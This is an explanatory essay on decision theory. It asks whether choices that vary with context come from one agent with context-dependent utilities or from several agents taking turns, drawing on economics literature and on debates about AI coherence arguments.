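# One Agent with Context-Dependent Preferences or Several Agents Taking Turns: Can Behaviour Tell Them Apart?

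## One agent or several: the question and the terms

Decision theory studies how choices fit together with beliefs and desires. It usually considers a single agent, meaning something (most often a person) that can deliberate and act. In the standard picture, the agent has one ranking of the things it might get and takes the highest-ranked one available. Much behaviour fits this picture only within a given context. Someone's choices may follow one ranking at the office and a different one at home. Such a person might be one agent whose preferences depend on the context, or several agents, each with fixed preferences, who take turns acting. Economists and philosophers use both descriptions, and the same question now arises for AI systems whose behaviour changes with the text they are given. Behaviour may not be enough to tell which description is right, and there may be no fact about which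 one is.

### Day and Night

We can state the problem with a very small system that picks a drink from any menu it is offered. There are only three drinks. By day it ranks coffee first, then tea, then water. By night it ranks tea first, then water, then coffee. The numbers below record these rankings, with higher numbers for drinks it ranks higher.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 0 |
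| Tea | 1 | 2 |
| Water | 0 | 1 |

We can describe the system as one agent by writing the whole table as a single context-dependent utility function U(x, k), where x is the drink and k is the context. Then U(coffee, day) = 2, U(coffee, night) = 0, and so on. The system picks the drink on the menu with the highest U(x, k) for the current k. "Context" here means any feature of the situation that choices vary with. For this system it is the hour, but it could also be the menu, the date, the state of the world or the prompt given to a language model.

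The several-agent description treats each column of the table as a separate agent, called a context-bound agent. The Day agent has a fixed utility (2 for coffee, 1 for tea, 0 for water), and the Night agent has another. A switching rule puts the Day agent in control by day and the Night agent in control by night. Since the utilities are the same as before, the choices from every menu at every hour are also the same. This holds for any number of contexts.

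### Preferences, utilities and choice functions

A preference ordering ranks options by comparing them in pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two usual conditions. The ordering is complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. Each column of the table meets both conditions.

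Theorists disagree about what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. If the revealed preference view is right, two descriptions of a system that match on every possible choice must also match on preferences, which partly settles the question of one agent or several before anyone examines the system.

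A utility function assigns numbers to the options in an ordering. If the numbers are ordinal, only their order matters, so the daytime utilities could be 100, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless because they depend on which numbers we choose. For example, an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above that of the first.

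Cardinal utility measures the distances between options as well as their order. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developed a way to measure these distances using lotteries. Suppose that by day the system can have tea for certain or a lottery between coffee and water, and we raise the chance of coffee until the system is indifferent. If the system values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, indifference at one half puts tea halfway between water and coffee, as in the table. Indifference at three quarters would give tea a utility of 1.5. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, so u can be replaced by a·u + b, with a positive, but not by any other function.

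That leftover freedom makes it hard to compare utilities across two columns. Two people can rank all options and lotteries the same way, even if one loves the best option and the other merely dislikes it least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that utilities do not support comparisons between people without further assumptions. The same holds for the Day and Night agents. Multiplying the whole Night column by 50 changes none of the choices the system makes at night for a drink at night, including choices between lotteries. This is expected with two agents, but the one-agent notation somewhat hides it, because U(x, k) looks like a single scale on which 2 by day equals 2 by night. Whether such a scale exists depends on an exchange rate between contexts, which is how much utility in one context an agent would give up for a unit of utility in the other. The choices in the table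 do not constrain this rate.

The last basic tool is the choice function, which records behaviour without any theory of it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, define it as a rule that assigns to each context the option or options the agent chooses there. In the classical theory, the context is the menu. Dietrich and List let it include more, such as background music, the temperature, or whether the agent is sober or drunk, so two different contexts can offer the same menu. We need this broader notion of context to describe the drinks system, which, when offered coffee and tea, chooses coffee by day and tea by night. No single ordering of the three drinks can account for both choices.

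An obvious repair is to count coffee by day and coffee by night as different options. The philosopher John Broome recommends something close to this: if the context changes how the agent perceives an option, the description of the option ought to include the change. But the theory may then stop ruling anything out. If options include all their circumstances, no option ever appears in two choice situations, so the agent's choices can't be inconsistent. *Objects of revealed preference* describes the economists' standard remedy, which is to restrict sharply what people may value, often to bundles of goods, and argues that the resulting utility functions misrepresent people who care about more than that. So someone has to decide what counts as "the same drink" before looking at any data, and this decision is easy to miss.

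### Equivalent for which data?

Two descriptions are observationally equivalent for a given kind of data if they predict the same data of that kind. People tend not to say which kind of data they mean, and this causes a lot of confusion.

*How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (Dekel and Lipman, 2009) describes a dieter who can commit in advance to a healthy dish, commit to a fattening one, or leave the choice open until dinner. She likes the healthy commitment best, the open choice second and the fattening commitment least. In a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, she expects to eat the healthy dish even if she leaves the choice open, but with some effort of self-control. In Dekel and Lipman's own model, she is unsure whether her future self will be tempted, and a tempted self always gives in. Suppose the healthy dish is worth 10 to her, the fattening dish 4 and the open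 choice 7. The 7 may be 10 minus 3 for the effort of self-control, or it may be the average of 10 and 4 at even odds. Dekel and Lipman show that their model can reproduce every ranking of commitments that Gul and Pesendorfer's can. But the two models predict different choices at dinner if she has left the choice open. With these numbers, she eats the healthy dish every time in Gul and Pesendorfer's model and about half the time in Dekel and Lipman's.

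Better data need not settle everything, however. Suppose the drinks system must fix a plan before it knows whether it will wake by day or by night. A plan names a drink for each case. Say the system values a plan at

¼ · U(drink by day, day) + ¾ · U(drink by night, night),

where ¼ and ¾ are its probabilities for waking by day and by night. Now define a new utility V that is half of U by day and one and a half times U by night, and set both probabilities to ½. Every plan keeps exactly the value it had. An observer who sees the system attend more to its night-time drink cannot say whether it thinks night more likely or cares more about night. Dekel and Lipman use this construction to explain why probabilities and utilities cannot come apart, on the evidence of choices alone, once utility depends on the state of the world. The usual way out is a convention, for instance that utility does not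 depend on the state, and they are careful to call it a convention and not a discovery.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, trace the difficulty to the same source as the problem with hour-stamped drinks. Several well-known sets of axioms appear to give each agent a unique probability, which is unique only relative to a decision about which outcomes count as constant. For example, treating a cup of tea at noon as the same outcome as a cup of tea at midnight can produce a different "unique" probability from treating them as separate outcomes.

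Researchers also disagree about which data to use. Gul and Pesendorfer, as Dekel and Lipman report them, hold that brain images do not bear on the economic part of an economic model. Dekel and Lipman partly disagree. They argue that if a model relies on some feature of a display to explain people's choices, and a record of their eye movements shows that they never looked at it, this is evidence against the model that would be foolish to ignore when data on choices are limited. Yet they would also set aside a direct psychological measurement of someone's utility if using it meant giving up a convenient model. That seems reasonable for economists who want to predict insurance purchases, but convenience is a much weaker reason for someone who wants to know how many agents there are.

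### Whose hour is it?

"It likes coffee by day and tea by night" is ambiguous because the times could refer to when the system chooses a drink or when it drinks it. Most of what follows depends on this distinction. If the system orders a drink at noon for delivery at midnight, noon is the choice context, in which it decides, and midnight is the outcome context, in which it drinks what it ordered.

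Utility might depend on the outcome context, which here is the time when the drink is drunk. Then there is one agent with the same preferences at all hours. It likes coffee by day and tea by night, so when it orders at noon for midnight, it asks for tea. Alternatively, utility might depend on the choice context, which here is the time when the order is placed. Then what the system wants changes with which agent is in charge. At noon that is the Day agent, which likes coffee and orders it even for midnight.

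| Time of choice | Time of drinking | Pick if the outcome context matters | Pick if the choice context matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | Coffee | Coffee |
| Night | Night | Tea | Tea |
| Day | Night | Tea | Coffee |
| Night | Day | Coffee | Tea |

The top two rows are within-context choices, where the system decides and drinks in the same context, and the picks agree. The bottom two are cross-context choices, where it decides in one context and drinks in another, and the picks differ. In general, utility could depend on the context of deciding, the context of drinking, or both.

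The orders in the table are evidence of whether there is one agent or two, but the strength of that evidence depends on what one assumes about the agents. Tea at midnight suggests one agent and coffee suggests two. But a Day agent might order tea on Night's behalf, out of consideration or as part of a bargain, and a single agent might order coffee because it is bad at imagining at noon what it will want to drink at midnight.

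Dietrich and List draw what is probably the closest published distinction to this one, between two ways in which context can affect motivation. They describe an agent by the properties it cares about in each context, together with a fixed ranking of bundles of those properties. Their Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind whenever she can. She always cares about the same properties, including politeness, but whether a choice is polite depends on what else is in the basket. Chocoholic Coco picks any fruit until a chocolate-covered one appears. Then the smell makes him hungry and he picks the largest, so the properties he cares about have changed. A drinks system like Pauline would always consider whether a drink suits the hour, whereas one like Coco would consider alertness by day and ignore it at night.

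The match is imperfect because Dietrich and List's framework includes only the context of choosing, not the separate context in which someone eats the fruit, and because even Coco keeps one underlying ranking throughout. They also note that their framework can describe an agent as having either fixed preferences over options as the agent perceives them or changing preferences over the options as they are. They require that if an agent cares about different things in two contexts, the contexts differ in some identifiable way. Any switching rule could adopt this requirement.

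### The answers on offer

Four answers recur in the literature. The first is that the difference is only verbal, since two descriptions that agree on all behaviour describe the same facts. The second is that one agent is the default, and counting more requires a reason. The third is that several agents are real if they fail to act as one, for example if Day and Night waste effort undoing each other's orders when both would do better under an agreement. The fourth is that the internal mechanism decides, whatever the choices look like. Defenders of the verbal answer have to explain when two representations describe the same facts, which is harder than it sounds. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines several kinds of representation that determine the same preferences, including state-dependent utilities, and finds that not all of them are psychologically equivalent.

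The answer matters in practice, first of all for prediction. Dietrich and List point out that rival explanations of the same choices may predict different choices in contexts nobody has observed, such as dusk. If the system is one agent whose tastes shift gradually with the light, a natural guess for its utilities at dusk is the average of the two columns: tea 1.5, coffee 1 and water 0.5. It would then take tea from the full menu, and coffee if only coffee and water were left. Neither Day nor Night, in charge for the whole of dusk, could make both choices, because Day would take coffee from the full menu and Night would take water over coffee. Other predictions are possible, since U(x, dusk) could be anything, there might be a Dusk agent, and the plain average assumes a one-to-one exchange rate between the two columns. But someone who believed in two agents and a switch would not have guessed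 the average.

The number of agents also affects whose preferences count. Suppose that at noon the system asks its owner to lock the tea away until morning. A single agent who knows it will like tea at midnight would have no obvious reason to ask. If a Day agent makes the request, it is one of two interested parties, and the other has not had a chance to speak. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose proposal Dietrich and List discuss, would base judgments of welfare on choices alone, even where no single ordering fits those choices. Dietrich and List think that welfare reduces neither to choices nor to preferences. If they are right, counting the agents will not tell the owner what is good for the system, but the owner would still need to know whether it is enough to ask the system at noon.

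## Why choices made within contexts fit both descriptions

The drinks system makes the same choices whether we describe it as one agent with a context-dependent utility or as a Day agent and a Night agent taking turns. The same is true in general of choices made within contexts, and the proof takes only a few lines. People often confuse this result with the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We need to separate the two claims before using either to draw conclusions about the number of agents.

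### The translation, both ways

The set of options and the set of contexts can be any sets. In each context, the system may face any menu of the options and receives what it picks in that same context, so all its choices are within-context choices.

Suppose there are several agents. The agent for context k has a fixed utility function u_k, and the switching rule puts that agent in control whenever the context is k. Define a single function by

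U(x, k) = u_k(x).

In context k, each option on the menu has the same value under U as it has for the agent in control. So this agent picks the option with the highest U, and options that tie under one description also tie under the other.

Suppose instead that there is one agent with utility U(x, k). Holding k fixed gives a function of x alone, u_k, which we can give to a separate agent that is in control in context k. This agent makes the same choices as the single agent would in that context, because the utilities are the same. Translating from several agents to U and back returns the original agents, so both descriptions contain the same utilities.

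More detailed data from within a context do not help tell the two descriptions apart. Both give the drinks the same utilities in that context, so every lottery over drinks has the same expected utility on either description. If the system makes more mistakes when two drinks are close in utility, the predicted mistakes are also the same, because the gaps in utility are the same.

Both descriptions still fit when the switch between agents is unreliable. If the Day agent stays in control on one night in ten, an observer who offers coffee and tea every night will see the system take coffee on about a tenth of the nights. The one-agent description can match this with a night-time utility that varies at random, taking its daytime values on one night in ten.

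The translation gives one agent for each context, so the number of agents depends on how finely we divide the contexts. If we treat each hour of the day and night as a separate context, the drinks system becomes 24 agents, 12 with each ranking. We could merge the agents that rank the drinks alike and get back to two, but the choices don't require this, because separate agents can have the same ranking.

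### What the choices leave open

Many other functions fit the choices as well as U does. Without lotteries, only the order of the numbers within each column matters, so we can pick a strictly increasing function f_k for each context and replace U(x, k) with f_k(U(x, k)). The functions can differ between contexts because each choice is between options in the same context. For instance, we could square the night-time utilities, making tea 4, water 1 and coffee 0, and leave the daytime ones unchanged.

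Choices between lotteries rule out squaring. In the original table, water at night is worth 1, halfway between coffee at 0 and tea at 2, so the system is indifferent between water and an even chance of tea or coffee. After squaring, the lottery is worth 2 and water only 1. The changes that survive have the form

a_k · U(x, k) + b_k, with a_k greater than 0,

and we can still choose a_k and b_k separately for each context.

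The freedom in a_k leaves the exchange rate between contexts open. We can multiply the whole Night column by any positive r without changing any choice, so within-context data cannot rule out any exchange rate. The freedom in b_k likewise leaves the relative level of the contexts open. If we add 1,000 to the Night column, the system's least favourite drink at night outranks its favourite by day, but its behaviour does not change because it never chooses between day and night.

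Predictions depend on the missing rate, r. The guess that a single agent at dusk would average the two columns was based on r = 1. If the Night column is multiplied by r, the two columns add up to 2 for coffee, 1 + 2r for tea and r for water, so three rankings are possible, depending on r.

| Exchange rate r | Ranking at dusk |
|---|---|
| Below ½ | Coffee, tea, water (same as Day) |
| Between ½ and 2 | Tea, coffee, water |
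| Above 2 | Tea, water, coffee (same as Night) |

Only the middle ranking differs from both Day's and Night's. Anyone who predicts it has assumed a rate between ½ and 2, and no choice made wholly by day or wholly at night can support that assumption. Supporting it would take a choice that trades one context against another, such as giving up coffee at noon to have tea at midnight.

### Few contexts and many

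If the list of contexts is fixed, some preferences fit neither description. Suppose that by day the system strictly prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee. A Day agent would need u(coffee) > u(tea) > u(water) > u(coffee), which is impossible. A single agent with utility U(x, day) would need to satisfy the same impossible inequalities. The preferences have to be strict, because a system indifferent between all three drinks could make any choices among them.

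With three drinks, both descriptions exclude most possible patterns of choice. There are three menus of two drinks and one menu of three. If the system always has exactly one favourite on each menu, there are 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 = 24 possible patterns in a context, and only 6 of them fit an ordering, one for each way of ranking three drinks. Over day and night together there are 24 · 24 = 576 patterns, of which 6 · 6 = 36 fit an ordering in each context. The one-agent description and the description with a Day agent and a Night agent both allow exactly those 36. If we saw one of the other 540 patterns, we would have to reject both descriptions.

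If the menu also counts as part of the context, there are eight contexts, four by day and four at night, and the system faces only one menu in each. We can give whichever drink it picks in a context a utility of 1 there and the others 0. All 576 patterns therefore fit one agent whose tastes depend on the hour and the menu, and they also fit eight agents who each handle one menu at one time of day.

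The two descriptions allow the same behaviour however many contexts there are, because each can be translated into the other. They allow all behaviour only when the contexts are so fine that no two choices in the same context can conflict, so their equivalence doesn't depend on their allowing everything. Limiting the contexts makes both descriptions rule out some behaviour, but they rule out the same behaviour unless the limit treats them differently.

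### Shah's construction

The best-known argument that all behaviour fits comes from a dispute about AI. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses why an AI should have anything to do with expected utility. The usual answer, called a coherence argument, is that an agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A very capable agent would notice and correct such losses, so we should expect it to appear to maximise expected utility. Many people inferred that such an agent would also pursue goals, and would be dangerous if those goals were slightly wrong.

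Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion about expected utility is true of everything. He starts from a policy, a rule that gives the system's action a after every possible history h of the world up to that point. Then he defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step and would get 0 at any step where it deviated. So whatever the policy is, following it maximises this utility.

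The definition works if all runs have the same length, but it needs a small change if the system's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose following the policy leads to a shutdown after two steps and earns 2, while a different first action would keep the system running for ten steps. A system that deviates at the first step and then follows the policy earns 0 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 9. Giving 0 to every step after a deviation fixes this.

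Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to pursue any goal, but each maximises a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit either. He adds that such an agent might even be intelligent, since it could contain an accurate model of the world that has no influence on what it does.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from conditions on preferences over lotteries, but Shah explains why these conditions do not rule out any behaviour here. Most of them concern probabilities. If the world is deterministic, they require only transitive preferences, and an observer who watches one history unfold can always meet this requirement by ranking that history above the ones the agent passed up.

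Shah's construction treats the entire history as the context k. The translation then gives one agent for each history, and that agent cares only about the next action. Since the history grows with each step, none of these agents acts more than once. We can therefore describe the twitching robot as one agent with complicated preferences about twitches, or as a series of agents that each twitch once. This means the construction is not evidence that every system is really a single agent with a single utility function.

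With the repair in place, the policy would still do best if its action had a utility of 1 after some histories and 1,000 after others, so the equal 1s don't establish an exchange rate either.

### Cycles, cities and dates

One objection is that coherence arguments assign utility to a fixed set of states of the world, not to whole histories, so a system that pays to go round in a circle is wasting money. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return. If outcomes are states and the traveller could have stayed put, the preferences are incoherent, because the traveller ends up back in San Francisco with $150 less. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may like round trips. Ngo points out that Yudkowsky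 treats such a case as incoherent, so Yudkowsky must have had states in mind.

Ngo doubts that we should restrict utility to states. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened, since the records may be lost or false. He also questions whether the traveller ever returns to the same state, since the traveller who arrives back in San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. We normally ignore such differences, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, though he still broadly agreed with the argument.

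Including the date in the context is enough to explain the traveller's endless trip, so we don't need to include whole histories. We can number the days 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. One agent might like San Jose best on day 1, Berkeley on day 2 and San Francisco on day 3. Or there might be three agents, each with a favourite city, who take turns choosing where to go. Both descriptions account for the trip if the favourite city is worth enough on its day. The cycle counts against them only if we require the preference between two cities to be the same on every date.

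The objection is right that avoiding cycles constrains behaviour once the states are fixed. There are also good practical reasons to expect an AI system to avoid them. If developers train a system by grading its results, wasted journeys will lower its score, and training will tend to remove them. Shah agrees that nobody would build his strange agents, but he argues that this is an empirical fact about the people and processes that make AI systems, and that the conclusion about goals needs it as a premise. That seems correct. The objection gives a reason to expect certain preferences, but Shah's claim is that intelligence and coherence alone don't provide that reason.

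The number of agents remains open whoever is right about this. Fixing the states rules out a cycle in an agent's preferences on a given date, whether that agent is the only one or is in charge only on that date. Ngo's side remark that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time bears more directly on the number of agents. If a system has one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday, we can't tell from the theorems whether a single agent has changed or a second agent has taken over.

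### Having goals and being several

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but offered a different test for goals, under which we should describe a system as maximising utility only if that is an efficient way to predict it. It is easier to predict a chess program by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code on paper. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then calculated which twitch had the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate.

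This test explains why we learn so little from Shah's utility function, since we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down. The result depends on who is predicting, because someone who knows nothing about computers may predict a laptop's behaviour best by treating it as though it wanted things. The test is also designed to detect goals, and it can count agents only if one description is shorter than the other. Translating one description into the other does not by itself create that difference. A program that stores U(x, k) as a table and a program that stores a list of agents indexed by k can be the same program with one variable renamed.

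Adam Bales also suggests, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that it is at least sometimes more important to work out what sort of goals, if any, an AI at or above the human level is likely to develop than to model formally how it makes decisions. This is sensible advice about risk, but it doesn't settle whether two conflicting goals in one system belong to one agent or two.

Part of Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) bears on how many agents there are. Her first reply to Shah is that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. This reply concerns goals, and the pressure could act on one agent or several. Her second reply is that an observer may be able to find a utility function that fits a system's behaviour even though the system's actual preferences conflict.

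She imagines an assistant bot that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes it can't use. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it has preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change, and will act differently once it does.

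Grace illustrates the idea of an inside with two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still for now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. So there can be a real difference inside even when present behaviour is identical, and that difference can show up in behaviour later.

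The example is persuasive partly because we already know how to count the people in a car. A machine has no separate bodies to count, and Grace admits it is unclear which internal features of a creature should count as its preferences. Her couple also act at the same time, each blocking the other, whereas context-bound agents take turns. A closer parallel is her example of two people who want to go to different places and keep switching who drives. They cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. This waste might be evidence of several agents, but to recognise it we have to see that one driver is undoing the other's progress, which requires comparing choices across contexts.

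Grace's remark about coloured balls shows how easy this step is to miss. She says that a creature which values "Tuesday-red" balls at 15 blue balls, and all other red balls at 10, is not incoherent and faces no obvious pressure from within to change. That is true if the day of purchase is part of what the creature values. A red ball that it bought on Tuesday is still worth 15 to it on Wednesday, and it will turn down an offer of 11. But suppose instead that it values every red ball at 15 on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. Then a trader can sell it a red ball for 14 blue ones on Tuesday, buy the ball back for 11 on Wednesday, and gain 3 blue balls a week. We might describe this creature as a Tuesday agent and a Wednesday agent, each trading sensibly by its own values, or as one agent who keeps changing its mind. To distinguish it from the first creature, the trader would have to come back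 on Wednesday and make an offer for Tuesday's ball, because both creatures trade new balls in the same way on any one day.

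## What limits on contexts, numbers and complexity add

If no one like the trader makes offers that span contexts, we might still try to count agents by restricting how we describe their behaviour. We could cap the number of preference orderings, refuse to treat trivial differences as differences between options, or prefer the shorter description. Each restriction counts against some descriptions, but it helps us count agents only if it limits one-agent descriptions more than several-agent descriptions, or the reverse.

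### Counting orderings

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ordering fits these choices, because a diner who ranked steak highest on the longer menu would also pick it from the shorter one. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) propose explaining such choices with several orderings, or "rationales". They look for the smallest set of rationales in which, for every menu, at least one ranks the agent's pick above the other options. The diner needs two. One ranks steak above chicken and applies when frog's legs are on the menu, and the other ranks chicken above steak and applies when they are not.

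The economist Amartya Sen explains these choices with only one diner. A kitchen that serves frog's legs is probably a good one, so frog's legs on the menu are evidence that the steak is good. Someone who always prefers good steak to chicken, and chicken to bad steak, could make these choices. The count is therefore two even if one agent with fixed preferences has to guess the quality of the food.

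The two rationales aren't unique either. Suppose the diner likes frog's legs least whenever they are on the menu. The rationale for menus without them has to put chicken above steak, but it can rank frog's legs anywhere because it never applies when they are available. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, objects that the method also lacks a switching rule to determine when each rationale applies. He cites a proof that the smallest set of rationales is unique only if one rationale is enough or the set consists of two exactly opposite orderings.

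With N options, a cap on the number of rationales excludes nothing unless it is below N − 1, because N − 1 rationales can fit any pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues prove this as follows. Take an option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, write a rationale that puts that option first, b second and the rest in any order. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the rationale with that option first fits. If the agent chooses b, the menu must be missing some option x, since the agent does not choose b from the full menu. The rationale with x first and b second then fits, because b is the highest-ranked option available.

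With three drinks, N − 1 is two. Of the 24 possible patterns of choice in one context, 6 fit a single ordering and the other 18 fit two, so a cap of two orderings excludes none of them. With more options, a low cap excludes nearly every pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of patterns that fit fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks towards zero as N grows, and for 20 options their bound puts it below 0.2 per cent. If someone's choices from every menu that can be made from 20 options fit two or three orderings, those choices are very unlikely to be random.

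It doesn't follow that two or three agents made them. Suppose a Moral agent and a Selfish agent share control of how one person spends Saturdays, and value the possible activities as follows.

| | Moral value | Selfish value |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3 | 1 |
| Cook for friends | 2 | 4 |
| Tidy the street | 1 | 2 |
| Watch films | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the Moral agent decides whenever its favourite available activity has a moral value of at least 2, and the Selfish agent decides otherwise. Each agent sometimes overrides the other. The person volunteers when the alternative is cooking, and watches films when the alternative is tidying. Yet a single agent who ranks volunteering first, then cooking, films and tidying, would make all the same choices.

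Suppose only the switching rule changes, so that the Moral agent decides whenever its favourite has a *selfish* value of at least 2. Given tidying or films, the person tidies. If volunteering is also possible, it is the Moral agent's favourite, but its selfish value is below 2, so the Selfish agent takes over and chooses films. No single ordering can produce both choices, so the count rises to two. Kalai and colleagues describe both switching rules in general form, as procedures that one person might follow. The agents and their utilities are the same under both rules, so the count rises because of how the agents switch.

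The number of rationales needed can also rise just because there are more options. In an example of Sen's, a guest at tea always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy. Suppose there are four slices, numbered from largest to smallest. Two rationales are enough to explain the guest's choices, one ranking the slices 2-1-4-3 from best to worst and the other 3-4-1-2. When all four slices are there, the guest takes slice 2, which fits the first rationale. When slice 2 has gone, the guest takes slice 3, which fits the second.

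Doubling the number of slices adds one rationale. The old rationales, suitably combined, handle any menu with at least two slices from the larger half, or with none. If a menu has exactly one slice from the larger half, the guest takes the largest of the others, so the new rationale ranks the smaller half first, in order of size. Kalai and colleagues prove that choosing the second best of N options needs at least log₂ N rationales, rounded up, so this method uses as few as possible. Eight slices need three rationales and a thousand need ten. The guest follows the same rule however many slices there are, so it would be strange to count each added rationale as another self.

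Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale takes even more rationales, over 9,400 if the scale has 10,000 positions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation would use two directly opposed rationales that the voter tries to balance in every choice. Their method can't produce this explanation because it assumes turn-taking by assigning each choice to a single rationale.

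Other economists model the selves as deciding together. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Reason-based choice*, explain people's tendency to pick an intermediate option as a bargain between the selves of one individual. But Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, find that even a complete theory of how the selves' preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. In the working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, they find that fitting each "mistake" typically takes no more than five "reasons", given some conditions on how the selves combine. They sensibly recommend collecting reliable information on the number of selves, but that information has to come from somewhere other than the choices.

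Finding the smallest number of rationales can also be impractical. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) show in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that the problem is NP-complete if the observer has seen choices from an arbitrary collection of menus, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data. Their proof uses choices that conflict in pairs. Two choices conflict if each chosen option was also available when the agent chose the other, so no rationale can fit both. The observer has to sort the choices into as few groups as possible without putting a conflicting pair in the same group. The problem is much easier if the agent always picks exactly one option and the observer has seen its choice from every menu, although the number of menus roughly doubles with each new option. These results concern the worst case, and researchers can often find useful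 bounds. For example, five rankings were enough for 500 household decisions about milk that Kopylov mentions.

Different data can identify the orderings much better. Suppose an observer of the drinks system has no clock but watches long enough to learn every drink it ever takes from each menu. From the full menu it sometimes takes coffee and sometimes tea. From coffee and water it sometimes takes either, but from tea and water it only ever takes tea. If every rationale gets a turn on every menu, they must all put tea above water. One of them must put coffee first, so it ranks coffee, tea, water. Another must put water above coffee, so it ranks tea, water, coffee. These are the rankings in the Day and Night columns.

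Kopylov shows that this often works. In at least 95 per cent of cases where two orderings generate data of this kind, no other pair could have generated the same data. Such data can also rule out every set of orderings, however large. *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart 2020) reviews a 1981 result that gives two conditions choices must meet to fit some set of orderings. If the system sometimes takes a drink from a menu, it must also sometimes take that drink from every smaller menu that includes it. And if it never takes certain drinks from a menu, removing them must not lead it to take any drink that it never took from the full menu.

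Even here, the observer has identified two orderings, but the number of agents who hold them may be larger or smaller. There could also be a Dusk agent that ranks tea first, then coffee, then water, since its choices would add nothing to what the observer has already seen. Or there might be only one agent. Stewart, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, interprets the orderings as different ways of evaluating the options, each of which a single chooser with unresolved values regards as permissible.

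### Households that take turns

Economists who study households have a similar problem, with prices and quantities in place of menus. They often know what a household bought but not who decided to buy it. A unitary model gives the household a single utility function. A collective model gives each member a separate utility function and assumes that they reach an efficient agreement, meaning that no other affordable purchase would make one member better off without making another worse off. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, work out what prices and quantities alone can reveal about such agreements, even if members share goods or care about what the others consume.

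The *Supplement to "The Collective Model of Household Consumption"* (2007) proves that purchases can rule out an agreement between M household members only if there are at least M + 1 purchases covering at least M + 1 goods. With only M purchases, each member might have dictated one, and with only M goods, each might consume a different good and nothing else. Cherchye and colleagues call it "situation-dependent dictatorship" when a single member decides each purchase, which is turn-taking with the occasion of the purchase as the context.

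Two members and three purchases are therefore the smallest interesting case. Suppose a household buys bread, rice and milk on three days.

| | Prices (bread, rice, milk) | Quantities (bread, rice, milk) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Tuesday | 1, 7, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Wednesday | 1, 1, 7 | 1, 1, 3 |

Monday's basket costs 7·3 + 1 + 1 = 23 on Monday. Tuesday's basket would have cost 7·1 + 3 + 1 = 11 that day, and so would Wednesday's. The figures are the same on the other days, so each day the household spends 23 when it could have bought both of the other baskets for 22.

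If two members took turns, one of them decided at least twice, say on Monday and Tuesday. On each day, that member could have bought the other day's basket for less than half of what they spent. If the member always wants more of something, no fixed utility function fits both choices.

The figures also rule out every efficient agreement between two members. Given how the household divided the goods, each member has a favourite among the three days, so at least one day is neither member's favourite. Suppose it is Monday. The household could have bought both of the other days' baskets for 22 that day and given each member at least as much of everything as on their favourite day. It would have had 1 left to make someone better off, so Monday's purchase was not efficient.

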